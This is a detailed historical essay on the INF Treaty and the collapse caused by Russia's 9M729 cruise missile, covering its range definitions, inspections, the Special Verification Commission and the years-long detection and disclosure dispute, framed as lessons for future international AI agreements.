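# The collapse of the INF Treaty over a Russian missile, and what it implies for AI agreements

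## What the treaty banned and how it was checked, 1987 to 2001

Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in Washington on 8 December 1987, and it entered into force on 1 June 1988. When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Russia took on its obligations. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty with the 9M729, a new cruise missile, which flies under engine power like a small aircraft. Russia denied the charge. After five years of argument, the United States withdrew on 2 August 2019 and the treaty lapsed.

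International agreements on artificial intelligence would also need a way to deal with a state that secretly breaks their limits on what it may build. The INF Treaty is a useful case because its negotiators wrote exact definitions and checks that were very intrusive for the time, but provided much less for what to do if one party caught the other cheating.

### The SS-20 and NATO's answer

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile ballistic missile with three nuclear warheads. A ballistic missile burns its fuel early and then coasts along an arc to its target. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) gives the SS-20's range as 4,000 kilometres. It could hit most NATO countries from Soviet territory, but not the United States. NATO had nothing in Western Europe that could hit Moscow.

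European governments worried that the SS-20 would make the American promise to defend them less credible. The Soviet Union could already destroy American cities with its longer-range missiles. If it now threatened Europe alone, an American president might hesitate to "trade New York for Bonn" (then the West German capital), as people put it at the time. If the Soviet government expected such hesitation, it might use the SS-20 to intimidate the European allies one by one.

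On 12 December 1979 NATO's foreign and defence ministers agreed on a two-part plan that became known as the dual-track decision. In its communiqué, NATO (1979) announced that it would station 108 American Pershing II ballistic missile launchers and 464 ground-launched cruise missiles in Europe, all with single warheads. The ministers also backed American talks with Moscow on limiting such missiles on both sides. Most of the allies thought the Soviet Union was unlikely to give up the SS-20 in negotiations unless it faced a similar threat.

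Nearly three million people demonstrated against the plan across Europe in October 1983. When the first American missiles arrived later that year, the Soviet delegation left the negotiations, and talks resumed only in March 1985. In June 1987 Gorbachev proposed a worldwide ban on both sides' missiles, essentially the "zero option" Reagan had proposed in 1981.

### What the ban covered

Article I of the treaty (Reagan Library 1987) required each party to eliminate its missiles in the banned range and never have them again. Article VI banned both parties from producing or flight-testing new ones and from producing launchers for them. The parties had 18 months to destroy "shorter-range" missiles (500 to 1,000 kilometres) and three years to destroy "intermediate-range" missiles (1,000 to 5,500 kilometres). The ban applied worldwide, so the Soviet Union could not keep its SS-20s by moving them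 to Asia.

The treaty's popular name is misleading, because the ban covered any ground-launched missile of the forbidden range that could deliver a weapon, whether nuclear or conventional. Horlohe (2015), a German analyst of American security policy, notes that people often get this wrong, and quotes a 1991 article according to which some Pentagon officials still had not understood it months after ratification. Either country could still build missiles of the same range for ships, submarines and aircraft, and that exemption caused trouble later.

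According to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* (2019), the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles by the treaty's deadline of 1 June 1991. The Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 and the United States 846. The U.S. State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) lists 654 SS-20s in the Soviet total, along with 80 ground-launched cruise missiles of a type that the Soviet Union had tested but never deployed. Crews blew up or burned the ballistic missiles and sawed the American cruise missiles in half lengthwise. Each country could keep its warheads and guidance systems.

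### How a new missile fell under the ban

Article III listed the missiles of 1987 by name, so it was clear that the treaty covered them. Article VII set the rules for missiles that did not exist yet, and the later dispute over the Russian missile depended on those rules.

The article defines a ballistic missile's range as its longest test flight, and a cruise missile's range as the greatest distance it could cover in its "standard design mode" if it flew until its fuel ran out. That distance is measured along the flight path as projected onto the earth's surface, so on a plain reading the turns count too. If a state fires a cruise missile 450 kilometres and it comes down with a third of its fuel unused, the missile is illegal even though nobody has seen it fly a forbidden distance, because it would pass 500 kilometres if it used all its fuel.

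Defining a cruise missile's range as the maximum distance it can fly makes sense, since its operators can make it turn back, circle or stop short. But that maximum is hard for outsiders to prove. The Congressional Research Service explains that one observed flight would probably not settle the maximum range, which also depends on the missile's fuel load, weight, altitude and course. Article II, which contains the treaty's definitions, also does not define "standard design mode".

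The treaty also applied its limits to whole types of missiles and launchers. If one ground-launched cruise missile had a forbidden range, every missile of that type counted as forbidden. Once a launcher had contained or fired a particular type of ground-launched missile, all launchers of that model counted as launchers for it. A state therefore could not keep legal and illegal versions of the same missile, or claim that most of its launchers served some other purpose. Inspectors did not have to judge each missile individually, and a single test at a forbidden range had serious consequences for the state that conducted it, provided that the other side could establish what had flown.

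The treaty allowed missiles for ships and aircraft, which engineers like to test from land first. Paragraph 11 of Article VII made an exception for these tests, but required that the missile be "not a missile to be used in a ground-based mode". The launch also had to take place at a test site, from a fixed launcher that was used only for tests and that an observer could distinguish from the launchers of ground-launched missiles.

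A state that wanted a banned missile could use this exception as cover. It could fire a missile 2,000 kilometres from a fixed test stand, which would be lawful for a naval weapon, and then fire a missile 400 kilometres from a truck, which would be lawful for a short-range army weapon. But if both tests used the same type of missile, the state would have a truck-mounted missile that can fly 2,000 kilometres, and the exception would never have applied to it. To show a violation, the other party would have to prove that two tests, perhaps years apart, involved one type of missile. American intelligence later accused Russia of developing the 9M729 in this way.

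### Inspections, and their expiry

Earlier arms control treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union had relied almost entirely on satellites and other remote sensors, which diplomats call "national technical means", to check compliance. The INF Treaty kept these and added on-site inspections in both countries and in others where they had stationed missiles, such as West Germany and Czechoslovakia.

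In the first 90 days, inspectors checked every declared site, 133 in the Soviet Union and 31 in the United States, against the figures each side had provided. Afterwards they watched the missiles being destroyed and confirmed that bases had closed. They could also make short-notice visits, 20 a year for three years, then 15 a year for five, then 10 a year for another five. Inspectors monitored two plants around the clock, the factory at Votkinsk in Russia, where workers had assembled the SS-20, and the former Pershing II plant at Magna in Utah. Up to 30 foreign inspectors could live beside each. American teams carried out 851 inspections in all, and the Soviet Union and its successor states carried out 540.

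Inspectors examined missiles at close range. In summer 1988, Roland Lajoie, who ran the American inspection agency, took a team to the Kapustin Yar test range to see an SS-20 destroyed. According to Lajoie in *The INF Treaty*, the Soviet hosts had opened both ends of the missile's canister so the Americans could measure what was inside, and several inspectors climbed in to keep dry when a rainstorm broke.

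But the short-notice inspections covered only sites on an agreed list, which did not include missile production plants, and the round-the-clock monitoring covered only plants that assembled ballistic missiles. Inspectors had no right to enter an unlisted factory, so even in the 1990s they could not have checked whether one was making a new cruise missile. Continuing the same kind of inspections past 2001 would therefore probably not have caught the 9M729, though it would have kept experts from both countries in regular contact.

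The ban had no end date, but the right to inspect ran for only 13 years from the treaty's entry into force. The Arms Control Association's *Agreement to End INF Inspections Signed* describes the agreement the parties signed in December 2000 to wind up the inspection system. Inspections stopped on 31 May 2001 because the 13 years were up, not because of a dispute. Steven Steiner had represented the United States in the treaty's joint commission since the 1980s. In a speech in Moscow that month, *INF Commemoration*, Steiner (2001) credited the treaty with opening the way to deep cuts in long-range weapons.

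After that date each side could still watch the other by satellite, and Article XII barred both from interfering with the satellites or hiding things to defeat them. The two sides also still had to exchange updated data every six months, and American monitors stayed at Votkinsk under START I, a separate treaty on long-range nuclear weapons. The inspection agency's official history, hosted online by the Federation of American Scientists, describes satellites as covering all activity relevant to the treaty, while inspectors saw a defined area for a limited time. But a satellite picture of a cruise missile on its truck does not show how much fuel the missile holds, and under Article VII the missile's legality depends on that.

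### The Special Verification Commission

The treaty set up a joint body, the Special Verification Commission, to handle disagreements. Under Article XIII, if either party asked, both had to meet there to "resolve questions relating to compliance" and to agree on improvements to the treaty. The paragraph that set up the Commission laid down no procedure, so the two countries agreed on one in a memorandum in December 1988. They would normally meet in Geneva, take turns as chair, form expert groups where useful, and keep the discussions confidential.

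This worked well through the 1990s. The Commission met 26 times in 13 years and produced a detailed inspection manual that covered even the inspectors' housing and meals. The parties amended the manual 16 times. The Commission's work was mostly practical, and both sides wanted the inspections to run smoothly. After the Soviet Union dissolved, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan took part alongside Russia and the United States.

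A dispute over compliance arose before the inspections ended. Russia complained that Hera, an American rocket used as a target in missile defence tests, was itself a forbidden missile. American officials were "puzzled", then replied that Hera fully complied with the treaty. The Russian delegation raised the complaint again over the following year and got the same answer. The Commission had no neutral member and no chairman with a casting vote, so the dispute remained unresolved. Missile defence targets were still on Russia's list of grievances in 2016, according to *Dispute Resolution Over Alleged Russian Breaches of the INF Treaty* (Houghton, 2016).

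Houghton also points out that the treaty legally bound the parties to attend meetings but did not specify what a meeting had to achieve. Without inspections to administer, the Commission soon fell idle. It met in October 2003 and not again until November 2016, when the United States brought its complaint about the Russian missile there.

### Leaving the treaty, and the missing penalty

A party whose complaint was not resolved in the Commission could leave the treaty. Article XV allowed withdrawal on six months' notice if a party decided that "extraordinary events" connected with the treaty's subject had jeopardised its "supreme interests", and the notice had to say what those events were. Scott Anderson, a former State Department lawyer, argues in *Three Ways to Leave the INF Treaty* (2018) that nothing limits what may count as extraordinary and that the other party has no means of contesting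 the claim.

General treaty law offered another route, material breach, under Article 60 of the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969). The United States never joined that convention but accepts the article as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed anything. A breach is material when it concerns a rule without which the treaty could not achieve what it was made for. A late data report would hardly qualify, but building and deploying a missile that the treaty bans almost certainly would. When the United States first went public in 2014, it spoke of a "violation", and the law blog Opinio Juris (2014), in *Is Violating “Serious Obligations” of the INF Treaty*, took the missing word "material" as a sign that the United States did not yet mean to use Article 60.

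When one party to a two-state treaty materially breaches it, the other may terminate the treaty or suspend some or all of it. Anderson thinks the difference is important. Under suspension, the treaty still exists, but the injured party stops carrying out its obligations until the breach ends. Termination or withdrawal ends a two-party treaty permanently. To restore the limits, the two countries would have to negotiate a new treaty, and two thirds of the U.S. Senate would have to consent to it.

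The INF Treaty set no penalty for violations, and no court had the power to rule on a complaint or order a missile destroyed. Beyond complaining in Geneva, the injured party's only legal remedy was release from its own promise. If Russia built a forbidden missile, the United States could gain the right to build forbidden missiles too, but ending the treaty to get that right would also make Russia's missile legal. Any pressure on Russia to scrap the missile, such as economic sanctions or new American weapons, had to come from outside the treaty.

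## How the missile was developed and detected, mid-2000s to 2014

Russian officials had complained about the INF Treaty for years before the United States accused Russia of breaking it. In January 2005 the Russian defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, reportedly asked his American counterpart, Donald Rumsfeld, how Washington would respond if Russia withdrew. *So Long, INF?*, by the arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis (2005), relays this story from the Financial Times. Russian sources said Rumsfeld "did not care" whether Russia left. The Pentagon denied this, and a spokesman confirmed only that the subject had come up in a general discussion. *Did Rumsfeld Propose Changes to the 1987 INF Treaty?* (2005), a post on Lewis's blog, Arms Control Wonk, reports a Moscow journalist's guess that Rumsfeld raised the treaty first and that Ivanov mentioned withdrawal only in reply.

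In February 2007, Ivanov proposed ending the treaty to Rumsfeld's successor, Robert Gates, at a NATO meeting in Seville. Gates later described the conversation to a Senate committee, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Gates*. Ivanov complained that the United States and Russia were the only countries that could not have intermediate-range missiles. Without the treaty, he said, Russia would put its new missiles in the south and east, to face Iran and China. Gates was not sure he believed this, and told Ivanov that the United States would not support ending the treaty.

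President Vladimir Putin made the same complaint in public that month at a security conference in Munich. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Two-Plus-Two Talks in Moscow Leave a Big Minus*, Putin listed North and South Korea, India, Iran, Pakistan and Israel as countries with such missiles. General Yury Baluyevsky, the chief of the Russian general staff, also objected to the American plan for missile defence sites in Poland and the Czech Republic.

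In *The INF Conundrum*, Rose Gottemoeller (2007), who then ran the Carnegie Moscow Center, a research institute, thought Russia had better options than leaving the treaty. She suggested that Russia try to bring other countries into the ban, or ask the United States for an exception to extend the range of one existing short-range missile. Extending the range, she wrote, would be technically simple for Russian industry. By the later American account, Russian engineers were probably already working on such a missile in secret.

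In October 2007 Putin told Gates and US Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice that Russia would find it difficult to stay in the treaty unless other countries accepted the same limits (Gottemoeller, 2007). Days later, however, Baluyevsky, who had called for withdrawal in February, warned of "irreversible consequences" if the treaty broke down, according to RIA Novosti's *Russian military chief says no need to give up INF Treaty* (2007).

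American intelligence later put more weight on Europe as a motive, judging that Russia wanted to coerce NATO's European members with missiles that could hit important military and economic targets there. Ground-launched cruise missiles are fairly cheap and hard to find, and they would spare Russia's stocks of long-range and naval weapons. Russia's deployments do not settle how much Europe mattered as a motive. In *Regionale Instabilität nach dem Ende des INF-Vertrags*, written evidence to a committee of the German parliament, Ulrich Kühn (2019) cited press reports of two battalions west of the Ural mountains and two east of them, and added that Russia could move the launchers across the country within days.

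Neither motive explains why Russia stayed in the treaty, which it could have left on six months' notice. Leaving would have freed the United States to build the same weapons, and Russia would have taken the blame. Developing the missile in secret avoided both consequences until it was discovered, and American intelligence believed this was Russia's plan.

### The missile and its tests

The first detailed public account came on 30 November 2018 from Daniel Coats, who oversaw the American intelligence agencies as Director of National Intelligence. In a statement to reporters, published by his office as *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia’s INF Treaty Violation*, he said that covert development had begun "probably by the mid-2000s". The Russian government chose Novator, a design bureau that specialises in cruise missiles, to develop the missile. Testing began in the late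 2000s.

The U.S. Department of State's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2020), an annual report to Congress, gives more detail about the tests. Novator's engineers installed a fixed launcher for the 9M729 at Kapustin Yar, in a part of the test range where Russia had previously tested legal missiles, and flew the missile "well over 500 kilometers" from it. To check that the missile worked from the truck that would carry it in service, they also fired it from a mobile launcher there, keeping those flights under 500 kilometres. Russia was testing a legal cruise missile at Kapustin Yar during the same years, and American analysts think it counted on those launches to hide the 9M729 tests. The test programme was complete by 2015.

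The legal missile was the 9M728, which the army fires from the truck-mounted launchers of its Iskander short-range system. The 9M729 closely resembles both the 9M728 and Kalibr, a Novator cruise missile that was legal because it was launched from ships and submarines. In October 2015 Russian ships in the Caspian fired Kalibr missiles at targets in Syria more than 1,500 kilometres away.

Lewis used these resemblances to identify the suspect missile two years before the United States named it. Arms Control Wonk's *Russian Cruise Missiles Revisited* (2015) starts with an announcement from GosNIIP, a Russian institute that builds guidance systems, that the 9M728 and 9M729 had finished their official trials. Russian designations beginning with 9M belong to the army, so the 9M729 was an army weapon. Lewis then compared pictures of the 9M728 and the short-range export version of Kalibr, and found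 that they matched in the respects that mattered. He reasoned that the 9M729 therefore probably matched the long-range Kalibr, which would give it a range of roughly 2,000 kilometres. He called this an educated guess.

Russian officials later said that the 9M729 was an upgraded 9M728, about half a metre longer because it had a bigger warhead and a new guidance system, with the same engine and fuel tank and a maximum range of 480 kilometres. According to an analysis in Riddle, an online journal on Russian affairs, the missile instead has extra fuel and an upgraded engine, which would give it a range many times the 500-kilometre limit. Russia never let foreign experts examine the missile itself.

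### Why the two tests were illegal together

A missile's maximum range is at least the distance it flies in a test, and may be much farther. The United States has never published the distances of the 9M729's flights, so suppose that one from the fixed launcher covered 1,500 kilometres and one from the truck covered 450.

The flight alone shows that the missile could travel at least 1,500 kilometres, which is well inside the banned range. But if Russia intended the missile for ships, the treaty's exception for naval tests made the flight legal. Satellite observations of the launcher and the flight cannot show what the missile was intended for.

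The 450-kilometre flight also looks legal on its own. The truck shows that the missile is ground-launched, but the flight shows only that its range is at least 450 kilometres, and the treaty let Russia have any number of 450-kilometre missiles.

If both flights used the same type of missile, both tests violated the treaty. The truck launch would show that Russia intended the missile for use on land, so the exception for naval tests would not have applied to the 1,500-kilometre flight. That flight would show that the missile on the truck could go 1,500 kilometres, although it flew only 450 that day.

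Coats's argument works only if the missile on the test pad and the missile on the truck were the same. If they were different, the naval missile was legal, and the army missile's legality depends on its maximum range, which a 450-kilometre flight does not show.

Photographs would not prove that, because missiles that look identical can have different fuel tanks inside. The Diplomat, a magazine on Asian affairs, suggested that proof would require methods such as intercepting telemetry, the data on speed, fuel and engine performance that a missile transmits to its engineers during a test. Plans of the missile or a source inside the programme might also prove it.

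A second question was which truck Russia had launched the missile from. If it had fired even one 9M729 from the ordinary Iskander launcher, the treaty would have banned every Iskander launcher. The Moscow Times (2017) quoted Lewis calling this possibility "a treaty compliance nightmare". Later accounts, including Riddle's, describe a new launcher that carries four missiles, while the Iskander launcher carries two. If that launcher was the only one involved, Russia could have returned to compliance without giving up its Iskander launchers.

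### How long detection took

American intelligence noticed the tests almost at once but took years to work out what kind of missile Russia was testing. Gottemoeller, by then the State Department's under secretary for arms control, explained the delay to a House of Representatives committee in December 2015. She said the United States had known since 2008 that Russia was testing a new cruise missile, but Russia could legally have been developing one for ships or aircraft. American officials "simply did not know until later in the test series" that it was for use on land.

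Most of the dates below come from the Congressional Research Service, which gives only a year, 2008, for the first tests. The lags are therefore approximate and count from the middle of that year. The Federation of American Scientists' *Russia Declared In Violation Of INF Treaty* puts the first launch in 2007, which would make each lag about a year longer.

| Date | What the United States did | Time since the first tests |
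|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Observed tests of a new cruise missile | |
| Late 2011 | Told Congress of its concerns | About 3 years |
| May 2013 | Raised the matter with Russia | About 5 years |
| January 2014 | Briefed its NATO allies | About 5½ years |
| July 2014 | Publicly found Russia in violation | About 6 years |
| November 2018 | Described the tests in public | About 10 years |

The technical difficulty explains the first three years. Until Russia fired the missile from a truck, no evidence contradicted the innocent explanation, and one or two truck launches would not have shown that it was the same missile as in the earlier tests. The difficulty explains less of the period from late 2011 to July 2014. According to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, the Obama administration had concluded by late 2011 that the tests broke the treaty. It then waited about a year and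 a half to confront Russia and another 14 months to publish a finding.

Part of that delay was procedural. Intelligence agencies judge what a missile can do, but several departments decide together whether a treaty partner has broken its obligations. The State Department distinguishes a "compliance concern", where the facts or the law are unsettled, from a "violation", and says that moving from the first to the second can take significant time.

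In February 2014 Republican senators Roger Wicker and Kelly Ayotte asked whether the administration had kept quiet about the missile to protect New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons that the Senate approved in December 2010. Gottemoeller's account is a reasonable answer for the period before that vote, since the United States did not yet know that the missile was for use on land. But officials already knew that Russia wanted to end the INF Treaty, and the senators debating New START did not hear about it.

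Even with these delays, the United States found the violation before Russia had a usable force. Russia deployed its first operational missiles in December 2016, about five years after Congress heard of the problem and two and a half years after the United States publicly announced its finding. Inspections had ended in 2001 and played no part in the discovery.

### What the public could check

From 2014 to late 2017 the American government did not publish the missile's name, and outside experts proposed several candidates. Some suspected the 9M728. Others thought Russia had only tested a naval missile from the wrong kind of launcher, which would breach the treaty but might have been careless. An October 2014 article in the Russian press gave this theory some support by citing a Defence Ministry source, who described a naval cruise missile flying 2,600 kilometres from a platform on land. The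 source said that testing from land saved money and made data easier to collect.

The Congressional Research Service thought the naval explanation was weak because it assumed a single faulty test, while the United States had collected data on several tests. There was also no public sign that Russia had offered this explanation in its meetings with American officials, although it would have been a convenient excuse.

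Pavel Podvig, a researcher in Geneva who specialises in Russian nuclear forces, was the most careful critic of the American case. In 2015 he favoured the naval explanation. By 2017 he had decided the violation was probably more than a technicality, and he had pieced together much of what Coats would later announce. People who knew the case had told him that the evidence the United States gave Russia included two launches a few days apart, one from a fixed launcher and one from a mobile one.

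Podvig saw that Russia could still argue that the launches involved different missiles. The treaty gives little guidance on how to tell one cruise missile from another. In the 1980s the two sides had treated the ground-launched and naval versions of the American Tomahawk as separate missiles, though they were nearly identical. Podvig suggested that Russia might regard what the United States called hiding the programme as careful compliance with the letter of the treaty.

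Sergey Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said in Moscow on 26 November 2018 that the Americans had once accused Russia of keeping the truck launches short by only partly filling the fuel tank. He said Russia had responded by explaining features of the fuel system that made this impossible. He also said that Russia had flown the 9M729 to its maximum range on 18 September 2017 and that it had covered less than 480 kilometres. That flight proves little, because the treaty counted how far a missile could fly, while Russia's defence, as Podvig pointed out, relied on how far this one had flown.

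Podvig mainly criticized the United States for keeping its evidence secret. By 2017 it had told Russia the coordinates of the tests, the Russian designation of the launcher's chassis and the names of the companies involved, so publishing these facts would have revealed nothing new to Russia. Podvig saw nothing in Coats's statement that the government could not have released in 2014, when doing so might have helped diplomacy. Instead the European allies had to support an accusation they could not explain to their voters, and Russia could say, as Ryabkov did in TASS's *US provides no objective data on Russia’s alleged breach of INF Treaty* (2018), that Washington had provided no objective data.

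Coats accused Russia of repeatedly asking for details so that it could find out how the United States had detected the tests. This is a reasonable argument for secrecy, because a government that learns which signals gave it away can hide them next time. But it only justifies protecting the sources, and Coats eventually published the outline of the case without revealing them. Disclosure also had some effect, since Russia denied that the missile existed until the United States published its designation in late 2017, then admitted it existed but called it legal. Russia still kept the missile, so there is no strong reason to think that earlier disclosure would have been enough.

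In January 2019, after Coats spoke, the commander of Russia's missile troops and artillery said that every ground-to-ground missile launched at Kapustin Yar, the disputed test site, between 2008 and 2014 had stayed within the treaty's limit, apart from intercontinental ones. This contradicts the State Department, which says the long 9M729 flights took place there during those years. The department has published no dates, distances or tracking data that an outsider could use to decide who is right.

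The public evidence is therefore mostly circumstantial. Russia admits that the missile exists and that Novator made it, and a closely related missile flies more than 1,500 kilometres. The proof that the same missile flew from the pad and the truck remains secret. Some evidence on range came later from the war in Ukraine. Ukraine's foreign minister said that Russia had fired 23 of the missiles between late August and late October 2025, according to The Moscow Times' *Kyiv Says Russia Using Missile That Sank INF Treaty Against Ukraine* (2025). One reportedly flew about 1,200 kilometres. If that is correct, Russia's stated range of 480 kilometres was false. The public evidence makes a violation very likely. Podvig himself allowed that Russia might be "technically in violation", but he doubted that the offence was grave enough to justify ending the treaty.

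### What the allies concluded

Allied governments could see some of the secret evidence. According to Podvig, people who had attended the early American briefings to NATO got the impression that the case had little substance, but by late 2018 several governments were convinced.

The Dutch assessment was the most significant. On 27 November 2018 the foreign and defence ministers wrote to parliament that the Netherlands could independently confirm that Russia had developed, and was now introducing, the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile with a range above 500 kilometres (*Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie*, 2018). *Standoff Over INF Treaty Enters New Phase* (Eckel, 2018) describes the letter as the first public corroboration by a NATO ally. The ministers also recalled that in 2007 Putin had called the treaty outdated and Ivanov had called it Russia's greatest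 military mistake.

German leaders reached the same conclusion, but they relied at least partly on American intelligence. Chancellor Angela Merkel said on 20 November 2018 that Russia had not kept to the treaty for some time. According to Eckel, the magazine Der Spiegel wrote ten days later that the United States had shared raw intelligence, including satellite images of a flight and evidence about the companies involved. German intelligence found the American evidence convincing. In December the NATO foreign ministers jointly endorsed the finding that Russia was in material breach. In January 2019 the German foreign minister, Heiko Maas, said that Russia should destroy the missile verifiably, according to SpaceWar.

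These statements are not equally strong evidence. One government's review of another's intelligence is a useful check on the reasoning, but a mistake in the original data could mislead both. The Dutch ministers claimed to have confirmed the violation for themselves, which would guard against that, but they did not tell parliament how. Kühn, who accepted that Russia had broken the treaty, told the German parliament in May 2019 that the world had still seen no proof, and that the Kremlin was using the lack of proof to present itself as the victim of the American withdrawal. He urged Germany to press for the release of more American intelligence.

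## Accusations, denials and counter-accusations, 2013 to 2018

American officials raised their accusation about the missile with their Russian counterparts in May 2013, eight months before they briefed NATO's European members. According to press reports collected by the Congressional Research Service, the Russians replied that they had investigated the matter and considered it closed. Elaine Bunn, a Pentagon official, told senators in March 2014 that this answer "was not satisfactory to us".

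Official publications from those years did not mention the dispute. By mid-2012, analysts who distrusted Russia had gathered signs of illegal tests from open Russian sources, and Michael Turner, the Republican chairman of a House subcommittee, asked the administration about them. Officials referred him to the State Department's next annual report on compliance with arms control agreements. Horlohe found that the August 2012 edition listed no Russian problem with the INF Treaty. In the July 2013 edition, the department wrote that nobody had raised a compliance issue during 2012. This was accurate, because Washington first complained to Russia in 2013, but most readers would have concluded that nothing was wrong. The administration had already briefed the Senate Foreign Relations Committee privately in November 2012.

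The Obama administration went public with its accusation on 28 July 2014, while Russia was backing separatists in eastern Ukraine. PBS (2014) reported that President Obama notified Putin of the finding in a letter that day, one day before the State Department published it. Secretary of State John Kerry also telephoned the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov. On 11 September, officials from both countries met solely to discuss the treaty. The Americans called the meeting a "useful exchange of views" that had not eased their concerns. The Russians denied the violation and complained that they had received no details.

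### What the annual findings disclosed

The State Department repeated its finding every year, adding a little each time.

| Edition | What the department added |
|---|---|
| July 2014 | Found that Russia had broken the ban on possessing, producing or flight-testing a ground-launched cruise missile of forbidden range. Gave no name, dates or evidence. |
| June 2015 | Stated that every missile of that type, and every launcher of the type that had fired it, was also illegal. |
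| April 2016 | Repeated the finding, but dropped a sentence from 2015 about the treaty serving the security of all its parties. |
| April 2017 | Listed the kinds of information it had given Russia and ruled out two other missiles. |
| April 2018 | Named the missile as the 9M729. |
| August 2019 | Described the tests from fixed and mobile launchers and called the violation a material breach. |

Until 2017, the department mostly explained the legal consequences of a violation while keeping its facts secret. The 2015 edition, published on 5 June (Reif, 2015, *Russia Still Violating INF Treaty, U.S. Says*), specified which launchers were illegal but not which missile was. The department published its fullest public account on 22 August 2019 (Bugos, 2019, *U.S. Raises Treaty Compliance Concerns*), almost three weeks after the treaty ended.

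Officials occasionally said more in interviews, but what they said could mislead. In September 2015 they described a missile that Russia had "flight-tested as a ground-launched cruise-missile system" to forbidden ranges. That was correct under the treaty, but most people would picture a long flight from a truck, and by the later American account only the fixed launcher had fired the missile that far.

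In 2017 the department ruled out two missiles. One was the 9M728, the main suspect for many outside experts. The other was the RS-26, a ballistic missile that some American analysts thought illegal. Russia had flown it about 5,800 kilometres in May 2012, and then twice over only 2,050 kilometres. The treaty counted a ballistic missile's longest test flight as its range, so the May 2012 flight put the RS-26 above the banned range.

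American negotiators had known about this gap from the start. Maynard Glitman, who led the INF negotiations, told senators in 1988 that a missile tested even once beyond 5,500 kilometres would escape the treaty, whatever distances it flew afterwards. The State Department later wrote to the Senate that the treaty might still cover such a missile if its long flight had used a different configuration, such as fewer warheads, without indicating whether Moscow agreed. The RS-26 may therefore have given Russia a legal way to build a missile for targets inside the banned range. The United States did not charge Russia over it, which is some evidence that American officials were applying the treaty's definitions rather than listing every missile they disliked.

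### What Washington told Moscow, and the Russian replies

According to the U.S. Department of State, by April 2017 the United States had given Russia the test coordinates, the chassis designation and the names of the companies involved. It had also described how Russia had tried to hide the purpose of the tests, and had told Russia that the missile had a range between 500 and 5,500 kilometres and was neither the 9M728 nor the RS-26.

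This list comes from the American side and gives conclusions and identifying details rather than raw data. It was still enough to identify the missile, because few Russian missiles could have matched the companies, the chassis and the test coordinates together. The department also reports more than 30 approaches to senior Russian officials and six meetings of experts between September 2014 and January 2019.

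Russian officials still said that they did not know which missile the Americans meant. In February 2017, after the New York Times reported that Russia had deployed it, the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that nobody had formally notified Russia of any compliance problem. Konstantin Kosachev, who chaired the foreign affairs committee of Russia's upper house, called the anonymous reports part of an information war, according to The Moscow Times. Peskov's statement cannot have been right, because Obama had written to Putin about the violation in 2014, and a Russian delegation had travelled to Geneva to discuss it three months before Peskov spoke.

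At a conference in Sochi in October 2017, Putin based his own denial on motive. He said Russia might have been tempted to cheat when it had no intermediate-range missiles for ships and aircraft, but now it had them. It is fair to ask why Russia would bother, but this is a weak defence, since a country with naval missiles could still have reasons to want some on land.

On 29 November 2017 Christopher Ford, an official on the White House's National Security Council, publicly named the 9M729. *US Official Identifies Missile Believed to Violate INF Treaty* (2017), from the Washington research institute CSIS, records the announcement. Russia, which had earlier professed ignorance, then acknowledged that the missile existed but said it could not fly a forbidden distance. The earlier professions of ignorance look worse because the general director of Novator, the missile's designer, had publicly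 mentioned successful tests of the 9M729 eight months before, at a March ceremony at the Kapustin Yar test range.

The United States announced economic and military measures on 8 December 2017, and the next day Ryabkov called the accusations "absolutely unfounded", according to RFE/RL. A year later, he cited the September 2017 test flight of less than 480 kilometres in Russia's defence. That test took place during Zapad-2017, a large military exercise, according to The War Zone's *Russia Admits Its Allegedly Treaty-Busting Cruise Missile Exists, But Denies U.S. Claims*.

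If Ryabkov was right, Russia had spent years in a damaging dispute over a missile that was barely different from the 9M728, which it already had. In DW's *Russia's controversial 9M729 missile system*, Steven Pifer, an arms control expert at the Brookings Institution in Washington, doubted that Russia would break the treaty for a missile that went only slightly beyond 500 kilometres. He estimated its range at roughly 2,000 kilometres. His argument infers Russia's motives and assumes that it did break the treaty, but it makes an honest disagreement over a few kilometres unlikely.

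Ryabkov also said that, to investigate the charge, Russia needed the United States to name the missile, identify the launches that broke the treaty and provide objective data showing that the missile had flown too far, according to TASS. He said that it had failed to do so. By then, however, Washington had published the name and, by its own account, supplied the test coordinates. The real disagreement was over the data, which the Americans withheld to protect their sources. American officials also said that Russia had never answered their questions about the long flights from the fixed launcher, which were the flights that mattered. Russia had its own records of every launch, so it did not need American data to answer them.

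Ryabkov added that Russia had almost finished its reply to the latest American request for information when President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty. Nobody outside the Russian government can check this. Even if it is true, the reply would have come more than five years after the first complaint.

### Two sessions of the Special Verification Commission

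In October 2016 American officials concluded that Russia was producing more missiles than a test programme needed, which suggested it was about to deploy them. The United States used its right under the treaty to call a session of the Special Verification Commission. American, Russian, Belarusian, Kazakh and Ukrainian delegations met in Geneva on 15 and 16 November. Afterwards the State Department announced only who had attended and that they had discussed compliance. Russia still had not acknowledged the missile, and in December it moved a battalion of the missiles from the test range to an operational base.

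The second session took place from 12 to 14 December 2017, two weeks after Ford named the missile. The delegations agreed that the treaty "continues to play an important role" in international security and promised to preserve it. Russia now denied both that the 9M729 had flown a forbidden distance and that telemetry from its tests pointed to a violation. Topychkanov, Kile and Davis, in *US–Russian nuclear arms control and disarmament*, found no progress in either session or in the other talks held between 2014 and 2017.

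Some experts had hoped for more, because the commission met in private and Russian officials could explain themselves there without losing face. In a productive session, according to the Congressional Research Service, the Americans would have listed the suspicious tests, the Russians would have brought the data recorded during those flights, and experts from both sides would have gone through them together. They could then have planned how to destroy the missiles if they agreed that Russia had broken the treaty, or written clearer rules for future tests if they still disagreed.

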